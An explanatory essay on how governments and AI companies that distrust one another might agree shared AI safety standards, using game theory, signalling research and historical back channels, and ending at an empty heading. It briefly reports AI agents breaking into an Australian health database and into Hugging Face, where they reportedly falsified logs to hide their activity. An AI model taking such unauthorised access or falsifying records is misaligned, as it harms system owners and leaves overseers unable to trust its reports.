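# Negotiating shared AI safety standards among parties that distrust one another

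## Who is negotiating, about what, and what divides them

Governments and companies that build or regulate advanced AI are trying to agree on common safety rules while suspecting one another of bad faith. When the United Nations Security Council met on 23 September 2026 to discuss the dangers of AI, Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told its members that such dialogue must not drift towards global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers", apparently meaning the United States, of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The next day Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, and they agreed to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents.

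A shared AI safety standard is a term, test, threshold or duty concerning the risks of AI that several parties agree to use. This includes far more than the numbered documents of standards bodies. Distrust is the belief that another party may lie about its position or break its promise. Rivals who distrust one another can still agree on some standards, and how much they can agree on depends a good deal on the kind of standard. Some kinds work even between governments that believe almost nothing they hear from each other.

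### Forms of shared standard, from the least trust to the most

Agreeing on a common vocabulary requires the least trust, because it reveals no secrets and doesn't limit what either party can do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, already has a classification of AI incidents that others could adopt. Even so, parties can disagree over words. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Trump wants the world to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. After the September summit the White House announced that both leaders had accepted the new term, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". This difference is mostly harmless, since everybody knows what both terms refer to. The meaning of "incident" matters more. In The Straits Times'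 *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

A common test makes scores from Shanghai and California comparable. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, adopted one, F.748.44, in March 2025. Its backers call it the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Each party can run such a test on its own machines and keep its model secret, but it has to trust the others to report their scores honestly, and it has to trust whoever wrote the test. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's evaluation work, and Chris Stokel-Walker points out in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) that whoever writes the benchmarks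 decides what counts as safe.

A duty to report incidents goes further, because a party must disclose bad news about itself. Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel, through which their governments would warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government first has to oblige its own companies to report serious incidents, and then both have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one notifies the other. Neither step helps if a government chooses not to share what it knows. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, argued in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China's conduct during COVID-19 suggests Beijing would close itself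 off after a major AI security incident.

A common danger threshold is a line beyond which all parties agree to treat a model as dangerous and act accordingly. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has suggested drawing it at models that improve themselves continuously without human involvement. If Washington adopted the same line, each government would have to judge its own laboratories against it and hold them back, with no assurance that the other was doing the same. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told an interviewer that both of them wanted at least minimal safety mechanisms. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian news report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which relays Reuters.

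The most demanding form is a verified limit on development, in which technical or institutional checks confirm that each party does what it promised. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a global slowdown of AI development. His proposal would become a verified limit if governments accepted it and found a way to check one another. The United States and China have nothing like this. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) stresses that the September arrangements have no verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

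The order is approximate. Working verification replaces trust in promises, so a verified limit arguably needs less trust than an unverified pledge. But before the checks have proved reliable, each side has to let inspectors near things its rival would like to see, and an undetected violation would harm the honest side more than a false test score would. Some unverified pledges on grave matters are easy to make. In 2024 the United States and China declared that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, presumably because neither government wanted to give that decision away.

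### The parties and what they want

The United States is ahead and wants to stay there. Trump holds that whoever wins SI wins, and Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes his promise to keep the lead over China. Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans would regulate through their own representatives and that other nations should do the same. He had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" before the same body a year earlier, as Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records, so this is settled policy. The policy still allows bilateral talks. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wants them to prevent misunderstandings, spread good practice in testing advanced models and establish a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Former American officials gave Vincent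 Chow a more self-interested reason for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), saying that the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This also gives Beijing a reason to send careful delegates.

China wants room to catch up and a say in the rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), a news analysis, estimates that China has access to about one-seventh as much computing power as America, and reports that officials in Beijing worry that talk of safety is a pretext for keeping it that way. They have often asked for looser controls on chip exports as a condition for talking about AI at all. China and America also disagree about what counts as a safety risk.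 Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, included political rumours spread with AI-generated content, whereas American diplomats at the Security Council's first AI meeting in 2023 warned against governments using AI to censor people. That disagreement would block a common standard for "harmful content" well before the question of how to check compliance arose.

Most other states build no frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, but they live with its effects. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent (a program that acts on its own) made by the American company OpenAI had got into a government health database. Britain's foreign secretary said the country wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security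 Council*). But when the UN consulted on its global dialogue on AI, governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, equipment and access, while nearly every other group put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A country with poor connections and no laboratories may well see being shut out of AI as the more immediate danger.

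AI companies have asked governments to act. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the Council for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common tests, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, which cover most of the forms described above. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. But the companies also have their own interests at stake. Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with proposals to block sales of chip-making equipment to China, and a Chinese state newspaper dismissed the slowdown as a bid for profit. Even if he is sincere about the danger, it is understandable that Beijing would not see him as a neutral adviser.

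International bodies can host talks and draft and publish standards, but they have little power to compel compliance. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, conceded in July 2026 that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the present climate. Independent scientists have even less formal power. The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI signs no agreements on anyone's behalf, but it can offer a description of the risks that does not come from a rival government. The panel has warned that policymakers need evidence and may get it too late to act on it.

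### Four obstacles that look like one

The "mistrust" that people often blame for all of the failures of these parties to agree is at least four separate problems, and solving one may do nothing for the others.

The first is fear that the other side will cheat. American officials have accused several Chinese companies of "distillation" on an industrial scale, meaning that they copied the abilities of American models by training their own on the answers. A White House official also accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI of illegally obtaining restricted Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government denies the charges, and Moonshot had not replied when The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) appeared. These accusations are weaker evidence about a future agreement than they seem, because China never promised to respect American export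 controls, which exist to hold it back. A Chinese firm that evades them breaks American law without breaking a Chinese promise. Still, an American negotiator who reads such reports will probably expect the same firms to evade a shared limit.

Each side's inability to see what the other is doing is a separate problem, and it would persist even if both were perfectly honest. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents from one country getting into sensitive infrastructure in the other. He finds it unclear how the first government could assure the second that this was not a deliberate attack. Even if the government were telling the truth, it might have no way to show it. It may also know little about what happened. Participants at a Brookings meeting in July complained that outsiders see little of how frontier laboratories manage risks internally, beyond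 the documents the laboratories choose to publish. Even the developer's own records may be misleading, since agents built with OpenAI models reportedly falsified logs to hide their activity when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that month.

Another conflict is over who gains. Even if both governments were honest and could see everything, a slowdown would tend to preserve the existing ranking, which suits the leader and hurts the follower. The replies to Amodei's proposal were about this conflict. Trump refused because America was leading and he wanted to keep it that way, and Chinese state media called the idea a ploy to delay China. Neither objected that compliance would be impossible to check, so a better inspection method would not, by itself, have changed either reply. A different bargain might help, such as one that pairs limits with access to chips or to the benefits of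 AI.

Non-recognition is the refusal to accept that another party has the right to take part, sign or speak for those it claims to represent. Washington deals with the Chinese government but refuses to accept that a UN body may govern AI, however sensible the rules. In The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Kratsios wants such bodies to confine themselves to sharing good practice. Non-recognition can also take the milder form of doubts about delegates. Seth Center, who led the American side in earlier talks with China, complains of a "scripted" approach, and American veterans of those talks wonder whether their Chinese counterparts have authority to negotiate at all.

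Those left out have the opposite complaint. A UN commission on AI launched in July 2026 has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives of Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but none from civil society. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Stokel-Walker that organisations working on the ground hear soonest from people AI harms. At the summit where the commission first met, a questioner asked how poorer countries could get real power over the rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". Leaving such groups out may make a text easier to agree on but give them little reason to respect it.

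Real disputes mix these divisions. To settle the quarrel over distillation, the two governments would have to agree on which copying is improper and how to gather evidence of it, and accept a result that costs somebody money.

### Bargaining with two parties and with many

A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail, and the party has no reason to accept an agreement worse than that. America's outside option is to keep developing AI while in the lead. China's has improved. An adviser to its government says that after the strong models Chinese laboratories have released since April 2026, Beijing may no longer feel the need to tie AI talks to chip supplies. A better outside option makes a party less willing to make concessions, but it can also make talking feel safer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to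 approve the discussions, though Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely.

A mediator is a third party that helps others reach an agreement but, unlike an arbitrator, cannot issue a decision that the parties have promised to obey. It can carry messages and suggest wording only if both sides tolerate its presence, so non-recognition can prevent mediation from starting.

Consensus is a way of adopting a text without a vote, when no participant objects strongly enough to block it. It avoids a count of winners and losers, and it gives each party something close to a veto. That changes little between two governments, because either could walk away anyway. Among the UN's 193 members, it gives the least willing state a large influence on the wording. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among all of them "almost impossible".

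Part of the reason is that the number of relationships grows faster than the number of parties. Two parties have one relationship to manage, while *n* parties have *n*(*n* − 1)/2, or 18,528 for 193 states. Not every pair matters, but the parties in those that do may want incompatible things from the same sentence. Larger groups can also split into camps. By July 2026 the American-led Pax Silica initiative on technology supply chains had 24 signatories, and 29 countries had signed up to China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the Brookings meeting worried that the two together would turn the discussion into a contest between blocs.

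Parties outside an agreement matter too. Clément Delangue, who co-founded Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model faced fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. An attacker could make the same switch. If two countries restrict what their models will do and a third does not, some users will move to the third country's models, and each signatory will then have to ask what its restraint has achieved. A third party can also provide what two rivals cannot give each other, such as a laboratory whose test results both accept or a benefit that compensates the side with more to lose. Whether additional parties help therefore depends on which ones join and whether the others will accept them.

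## Why distrust blocks agreements that both sides would prefer

Suspicion that a rival is lying now, or will break its promise later, can keep two governments from signing an agreement that both would prefer to none. The political scientist James Fearon explained how in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), which examines why rational states ever fight. War takes lives and money, so two enemies would do better to agree in advance on the division that fighting would probably produce. Fearon showed that such a bargain exists under very broad conditions, so something must stop leaders from finding it or relying on it.

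An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies his reasoning to AI and starts with two invented countries. Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a war that would cost each of them a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over. By fighting, Strongland can expect 80 − 10 = 70% of the prize, and Weakville 20 − 10 = 10%. Any peaceful split that gives Strongland between 70% and 90% is better for both.

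### Hidden strength and promises that nobody can enforce

Private information can prevent this bargain when the side that holds it has a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose Weakville has secretly built a weapon that makes the odds even. It now expects 50 − 10 = 40% from a war, so it will let Strongland have 60% at most. Strongland still believes it has an 80% chance of winning, so it refuses anything below 70%. Weakville can say that it has the weapon, but it would say the same if it had none. It could also show Strongland the weapon, but Strongland might then build a defence against it.

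The same difficulty arises when the alternative to agreement is an unrestrained race to build frontier AI, with its accidents, misuse and expense, instead of a war. A Chinese negotiator has a reason to make his country's laboratories look weak if he wants looser chip controls, and strong if he wants to show that China can manage without American chips. His American counterpart therefore can't tell much from either claim. Proof is awkward too, because a government that demonstrated how its AI breaks into a particular network would show the owner which vulnerabilities to fix.

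Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly bind itself to a bargain that both sides prefer. Suppose Weakville has no secret weapon, both sides agree on the odds, and Strongland offers a fair 80–20 split. Both know that Strongland's chance of winning will rise to 95% next year. Weakville would then lose more by fighting than it could hope to gain, so Strongland could take back everything it had conceded. Even if Strongland sincerely promises not to, no court can enforce the promise, so Weakville may decide to fight now, before its odds get worse.

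Rapid progress in AI could produce such a shift in power. The LessWrong essay sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and attributes it more to the commitment problem than to private information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. These arguments are theoretical, and there have been no past superintelligence races to check them against. They do show that openness has limits. If Washington and Beijing could read each other's files, that would solve the problem of private information, but neither would know what the other would do with a decisive lead.

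Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, so even if supremacy in AI cannot be divided, that is not a separate, third explanation. Two states could draw lots for the prize, with odds that matched their strength, and both would do better on average than by fighting for it, but the loser might not hand the prize over. With AI, the winner could instead pay the loser a share of the economic benefits, but the loser would have to believe that the payments would continue.

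### How much trust is enough

A negotiator whose rival might cheat needs to know how likely cheating must be before an agreement is no longer worth making. In game theory, the answer depends on what each side would gain from cheating. Here cooperating means holding back dangerous AI development, and defecting means racing. Each side's payoff is R if both cooperate, T if it defects while its rival cooperates, S if it cooperates while its rival defects, and P if both defect.

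| What the two sides do | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 3 | 4 |
| One side races while its rival holds back (T) | 4 | 3 |
| Both race (P) | 2 | 2 |
| One side holds back while its rival races (S) | 0 | 0 |

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a prisoner's dilemma to describe the view they oppose. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that equals the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Each side scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does (4 against 3 if the rival holds back, 2 against 0 if it races). Both sides therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Swapping the 3 and the 4 turns this into an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate. Each side then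 does best by matching its rival, and both holding back is as stable an outcome as both racing.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) studies what happens when each side knows its own preferences but not the other's. In such a model, a trustworthy government would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit it. Two trustworthy governments can end up racing because each thinks the other is probably untrustworthy, or thinks the other distrusts it and will race out of fear.

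The trust threshold is the lowest probability of the other side cooperating at which cooperating is worth the risk. Write *t* for the probability that the rival cooperates. A government that cooperates can expect *t*R + (1 − *t*)S. If it defects, it can expect *t*T + (1 − *t*)P. Cooperating is at least as good when

*t*R + (1 − *t*)S ≥ *t*T + (1 − *t*)P.

Collecting the terms gives *t*(R − T) ≥ (1 − *t*)(P − S), and so, for an assurance game,

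*t* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S is what a government loses by trusting a rival that cheats, and R − T is what it loses by racing against a rival that would have cooperated. With the payoffs of the assurance game, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. A government that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of keeping the bargain should therefore refuse it, even though it would much prefer that both sides keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma the formula gives a threshold of 2. No probability is that high, so no amount of trust makes cooperation worthwhile.

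Early warning changes the result even if nobody becomes more honest. If a government would notice cheating in time to restart its own programme, the rival's head start would hurt it less. Suppose this raises S from 0 to 1. The threshold then falls to 1 / (1 + 1), or 1/2, so the government with a 60% estimate should now accept. How much S rises depends mainly on how quickly the government detects the cheating.

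Adding parties raises the level of trust required. If an agreement holds only when four other governments all cooperate, and each does so independently with probability *t*, the chance that all four cooperate is *t*⁴. That chance has to reach 2/3, so *t* must be about 0.90. Early warning would lower the required *t* to about 0.84. But governments don't act independently, and if three of the four simply follow the fourth, the original 2/3 is enough. An agreement can also survive cheating by a state that has no frontier laboratories, so the calculation fits a handful of major AI powers better than the whole UN.

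The payoffs here are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of their own payoffs carries much meaning. The threshold depends on the size of the payoffs, so 2/3 is not a measurement. The formula is useful for seeing what a negotiator can change, which includes both trust itself and the loss from misplaced trust. The loss is often easier to change.

### Why statements fail and sacrifices sometimes work

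Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is trustworthy, and the rival's leader declares that he wants AI to be safe for everyone. Even an untrustworthy leader would say this, since it requires no sacrifice and might make the listener less wary. The government's estimate should therefore stay at 1/2, below the threshold of 2/3.

Now suppose the rival does something that a trustworthy government would always do and an untrustworthy one would do only half the time. Out of 100 rivals, 50 of each kind, all 50 trustworthy ones and 25 of the others would do it. The estimated chance that the rival is trustworthy therefore rises from 1/2 to 50 out of 75, or 2/3. A government that starts with an estimate of only 1/5 needs a much stronger signal to reach 2/3, one that an untrustworthy rival would send at most one time in eight.

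Expense alone doesn't make a signal informative. In the table, a trustworthy government moves from 2 to 4 by gaining its rival's trust, and an untrustworthy one makes the same gain by exploiting that trust. If a gesture lowers either government's payoff by 1.5, both will still find it worth making, so the observer learns nothing from it. Kydd found that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A good signal should therefore hurt a cheat more than an honest party, and giving up the means of cheating does this better than spending money.

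*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* discusses the case of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union. In 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Washington declined and called the move propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and had little to lose by pausing. In December 1988 he told the UN that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks, and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. This was much harder to dismiss, because a government planning to invade Western Europe would hardly have begun by disbanding the divisions it needed. An observer could still have attributed the cuts to poverty, since they saved money that the Soviet economy badly needed, and George H. W. Bush's new administration spent months reviewing its policy. But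 even if poverty was the reason, the cuts left the Soviet Union less able to attack.

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for distrustful parties to signal good faith gradually. One side announces a small conciliatory step in advance, invites the other to respond in kind without requiring it, and takes the step on schedule. It continues for a while even if it gets no answer. Each step is small enough that the side taking it can still defend itself, and the steps grow if the other side responds. If the other side exploits one of them, the first side answers firmly but in proportion. Two parties with very little trust can begin this way because a small step requires less trust than a grand bargain.

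Osgood was right to make the early steps unconditional, and later work on signalling helps to explain why. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a tension between getting cooperation soon and building long-term trust. If a government is certain to match whatever its rival does, even a rival that means harm has good reason to cooperate for now, so its cooperation is weak evidence of its intentions. Strict tit-for-tat may therefore suit a standard that only has to work next year, but be a poor test of whether a rival can be trusted with something more dangerous.

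Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's theory in the laboratory by having people play his version of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel threatened. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, which would make reassurance hopeless. Others reply that a well-meaning state can always find a signal risky enough to be credible but safe enough to send. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports that the results strongly supported the direction of the effects the theory predicts. The volunteers were not risking their countries' security, so this is better evidence about how people reason than about how much risk a government would take.

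In AI, an American offer to sell China advanced chips would be a costly signal, because a government bent on dominating China would be unlikely to make it. Trump has ruled this out. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he wants only "older chips" to go to China and would accept selling none. His position is understandable, since such an offer could also be too risky to make. Domestic steps are safer. A government that requires its own laboratories to test their models gets most of the benefit whatever its rival does, and the rival can see it keep the rule despite complaints from its companies.

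### Which game is AI development?

Much of the disagreement about AI talks is about payoffs. Trump expressed one side of it at a news conference on 20 November 2026, when he said "Whoever wins SI wins" (Shen and Wang, 2026, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times). He had said the same at greater length to the UN General Assembly in September, promising to encourage SI and "not rein it in", according to RedState's *Trump* (2026).

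Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the serious argument behind the slogan before attacking it. AGI could automate most labour, including research, and so speed up economic and military progress enormously. If AI systems also improved AI research, a lead of a few months might turn into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of everyone else. A country would then be in grave danger if a hostile rival got there first, and the rival is probably racing too. Some people add that slowing down would not improve safety much, because researchers need advanced systems to learn how to make them safe.

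If this is right, T is very large and S is very low, and the large T makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. But fear of losing can cause a race even when neither side wants to exploit the other. In the assurance game from the table, if S falls from 0 to −10 because the loser of the race loses everything, the threshold of trust needed to hold back rises from 2/3 to 12/13, or about 0.92. Two governments that would both much rather hold back will then race unless each is almost certain that the other will hold back.

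*Racing to the Precipice*, an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in a journal in 2016, examines how such a race affects safety. Each team has some level of capability and decides how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the most capability left after subtracting its care builds the powerful AI first. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*, its level of care on a scale from 0 to 1. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

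Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader takes care *s*, measured as its chance of avoiding disaster, the follower can win only by taking less care than *s* − *d*. Its chance of a safe victory is then just under *s* − *d*, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, where *e* is the enmity between them. The follower will therefore take the risk whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so a leader that wants to stay ahead can take no more care than that. With a lead of 0.1 and complete enmity, the winner avoids disaster one time in ten. If enmity falls to 0.25, the winner avoids it four times in ten.

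More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in this model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows how close its rival is also knows how much care it must give up to win. Fearon, by contrast, sees hidden strength as an obstacle to agreement. Both can be right if this knowledge helps rivals while they are bargaining but hurts them once they have stopped trying to reach a deal. Until they reach an agreement, governments may be wiser to share what they know about dangers and accidents than to reveal how strong their best models are.

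The model also partly supports Washington's position. A bigger lead lets the leader take more care, so helping the follower catch up could make the leader more reckless. But this holds only if the leader gives up some of its lead to improve safety, which a government that wants to stay ahead forever will never do.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma and call a race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring overwhelming power, and argue that this makes the race extremely dangerous, because rivals may attack before they lose and the winner may not be able to control what it has built. Racing alone is then worse than both sides holding back, even for the side that wins. They think the preference for mutual restraint is extreme,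 though a mild one is enough for their analysis. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They list several independent ways a race could end in catastrophe (loss of control over AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war and others), and lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone still pays 4 and mutual restraint 3. Their argument depends more on doubts about what a state would gain by winning the race. A state may need to be far ahead to dominate the others, and its rivals can steal its models, copy them by distillation or sabotage its data centres. If these doubts lowered the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, with the other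 payoffs unchanged, the game would become an assurance game with a threshold of 1/2. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible, and each side influences what the other does.

They also mention, without endorsing it, the more radical possibility that the dangers of a race might be worse than a rival's victory. The payoff from holding back while a rival races (S) would then be higher than the payoff when both race (P), so a country should hold back even if its rival raced. Few governments are likely to accept this.

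Katzke and Futerman have the stronger case if the risks are as bad as they believe. But governments negotiate according to their own beliefs about the risks, and a leader who thinks the dangers are exaggerated has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma even if the dangers are real.

### What negotiation can achieve in each game

In an assurance game, negotiators mostly have to change what each side expects the other to do. Neither side wants to cheat on a cooperative partner, so a modest agreement with early warning and a few costly signals can be enough, with no need for punishments. But the agreement is fragile, because an accusation or an unexplained accident can push trust below the level cooperation requires, and then both sides race although neither wanted to.

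Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would cheat even if it were sure the other would comply. The agreement has to change the payoffs. It can use penalties to lower T, the payoff from cheating while the other side complies, or it can raise R, the payoff when both comply, by offering access to chips or a share of AI profits. If the two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, the fear of losing future cooperation can also lower T. This deterrent is weakest when one side expects to win permanently, because it would then no longer need anyone's cooperation.

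Evidence about the dangers of AI can convince a leader that racing alone would be disastrous, which removes the incentive to do it. But the evidence will persuade a rival only if the rival trusts its source, so Beijing may take findings from the UN panel or from its own laboratories more seriously than American ones.

The payoffs also differ from one AI agreement to another. Suppose that, in a channel for reporting accidents, mutual reporting is worth 4 (R) to each government. Mutual silence is worth 2, as is keeping quiet while receiving the rival's warnings, and reporting alone is worth 1. The trust threshold is then 1 / (2 + 1), or 1/3, so two governments that should refuse a common limit on development could still sensibly agree to the channel. Some agreements need no trust at all, because a country that signs loses nothing if others ignore them. Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying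 the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) describes the Carolina Principles, a non-binding statement in favour of light regulation, which the G20 countries, including China and Russia, accepted in August 2026.

Beijing also has to work out whether Trump sees AI mainly as a shared danger or as a race to win. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In November he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because SI "may be too super". At the same news conference, he said that whoever wins SI wins. He may have changed his mind about the dangers, or he may want guardrails that don't slow America down. He could have made all of these statements without meaning them, so China's negotiators have little reason to revise their estimate of his views until he agrees to something that would lose him the lead if he were lying.

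## Making contact: secret channels and unofficial talks

Governments need to talk to reassure each other, but leaders who have publicly accused each other of cheating are often afraid to be seen talking. Some use a back channel, which is secret communication between the leaders of opposing sides, either directly or through go-betweens. Others start with an unofficial dialogue, often called Track II, in which experts or former officials talk without binding their governments. Outsiders may know that such a dialogue exists, but they seldom know who said what.

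*Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict* (Pruitt, 2008) examines back channels in conflicts far more violent than the quarrel over AI. A leader who openly contacts an enemy can lose his reputation, his office or his life. If he makes contact secretly, he can keep denouncing the enemy in public, and if the contact leaks, he can deny it or say that the go-between had no authority. Secret talks can also start without preconditions, whereas before open talks each side tends to demand a ceasefire or disarmament from the other, and neither wants to go first. A public meeting can also look like accepting the adversary's right to speak for its people, so meeting secretly lets a government find out what the adversary wants without conceding that right.

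People also bargain more freely in private. In open sessions, delegates repeat official positions for their supporters at home, and almost any concession hurts someone in a large delegation, who then blocks it. Two or three people meeting privately can suggest an idea and withdraw it if the other side isn't interested, because everyone understands that only the formal talks are binding.

### From passing messages to meeting

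In the 1980s, meeting Gerry Adams would have been politically disastrous for a British prime minister. Adams led Sinn Fein, the political wing of the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Adams did talk to John Hume, who led a moderate party that also wanted a united Ireland. Hume talked to officials of the Irish Republic, and they talked to British officials. Each conversation looked ordinary, so journalists didn't notice that the chain was carrying messages between Adams and the British government. The chain also helped because each person in it could believe the next, even though Adams and the British government had little reason to believe each other.

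Go-betweens can garble a message, or overstate a side's flexibility because they badly want an agreement. Leaders who use several channels can compare what they hear and keep communicating if one is exposed. When a journalist revealed a separate channel between British intelligence and Adams's lieutenant Martin McGuinness in 1993, it had to close, but messages still passed through Hume and through Alec Reid, a Catholic priest who had persuaded Hume and Adams to talk.

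From 1988 the two sides also exchanged small conciliatory gestures, much as Osgood had recommended. A British official said it was difficult to imagine defeating the IRA militarily, and the IRA once stopped fighting for three days. Violence continued between these gestures, which were easy to miss. After about nine years of secret contact, formal talks began at Stormont, near Belfast, and led to the Good Friday Agreement of 1998.

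In South Africa, the white minority government and the banned African National Congress (ANC) needed fewer go-betweens. Nelson Mandela, then in prison, decided in 1985 to seek talks. He thought a military victory was very distant at best and took a hospital visit from the minister of justice as a sign of interest. Secret meetings began in 1986, and from 1987 people close to the government also met ANC leaders in exile. The government insisted that any future system keep private ownership. The ANC's representatives tried to assure it that they did not oppose this, though their movement was divided on the point. In 1989 Mandela met President P. W. Botha in secret to show him that the ANC's leaders were reasonable men.

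Secret contact remained useful after the government released Mandela and legalised the ANC. In March 1990 police shot at ANC demonstrators, and the ANC cancelled the open talks planned for April. Mandela still met the new president, F. W. de Klerk, in private, and open negotiations began in May.

The 1993 Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) were secret throughout. PLO officials attended all 12 meetings. Israel sent two university professors in close touch with members of its government to the first five, and officials to the last seven. Israel also asked Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, to check that the PLO's representative in Norway spoke for its chairman, Yasser Arafat. Jan Egeland, a Norwegian diplomat involved in the talks, later estimated that the negotiators spent at least 90% of their waking hours on real negotiation, while the delegates to the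 open Israeli–Palestinian talks in Washington spent nearly all of theirs blaming each other. Egeland was not a neutral judge, but the Oslo group reached an agreement within ten months and the Washington delegates did not.

That agreement failed. Hamas and other armed groups that had taken no part continued their attacks, Israel retaliated, and an Israeli opponent of the agreement assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. The agreement also left the issue of Israeli settlements unresolved, and settlers kept moving to the West Bank. Pruitt thinks Palestinians who lived there would have pressed the issue if they had taken part in the talks. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, go-betweens used secret talks to bring in most of the groups that could have wrecked a peace agreement, and voters approved the result in a referendum.

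Pruitt concludes that secrecy does no harm in itself, but that a quick agreement among a few people is fragile. Two cases can't prove this, because the conflicts differed in many other ways, and he concedes that broader talks at Oslo might have produced no agreement at all. His warning still applies to AI. If Trump and Xi privately agreed on a limit for frontier models, they would need the cooperation of companies that had no part in the deal and stood to lose money from it. An incident channel depends on fewer people, so two governments could arrange one in secret more safely.

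### When rivals are willing to talk

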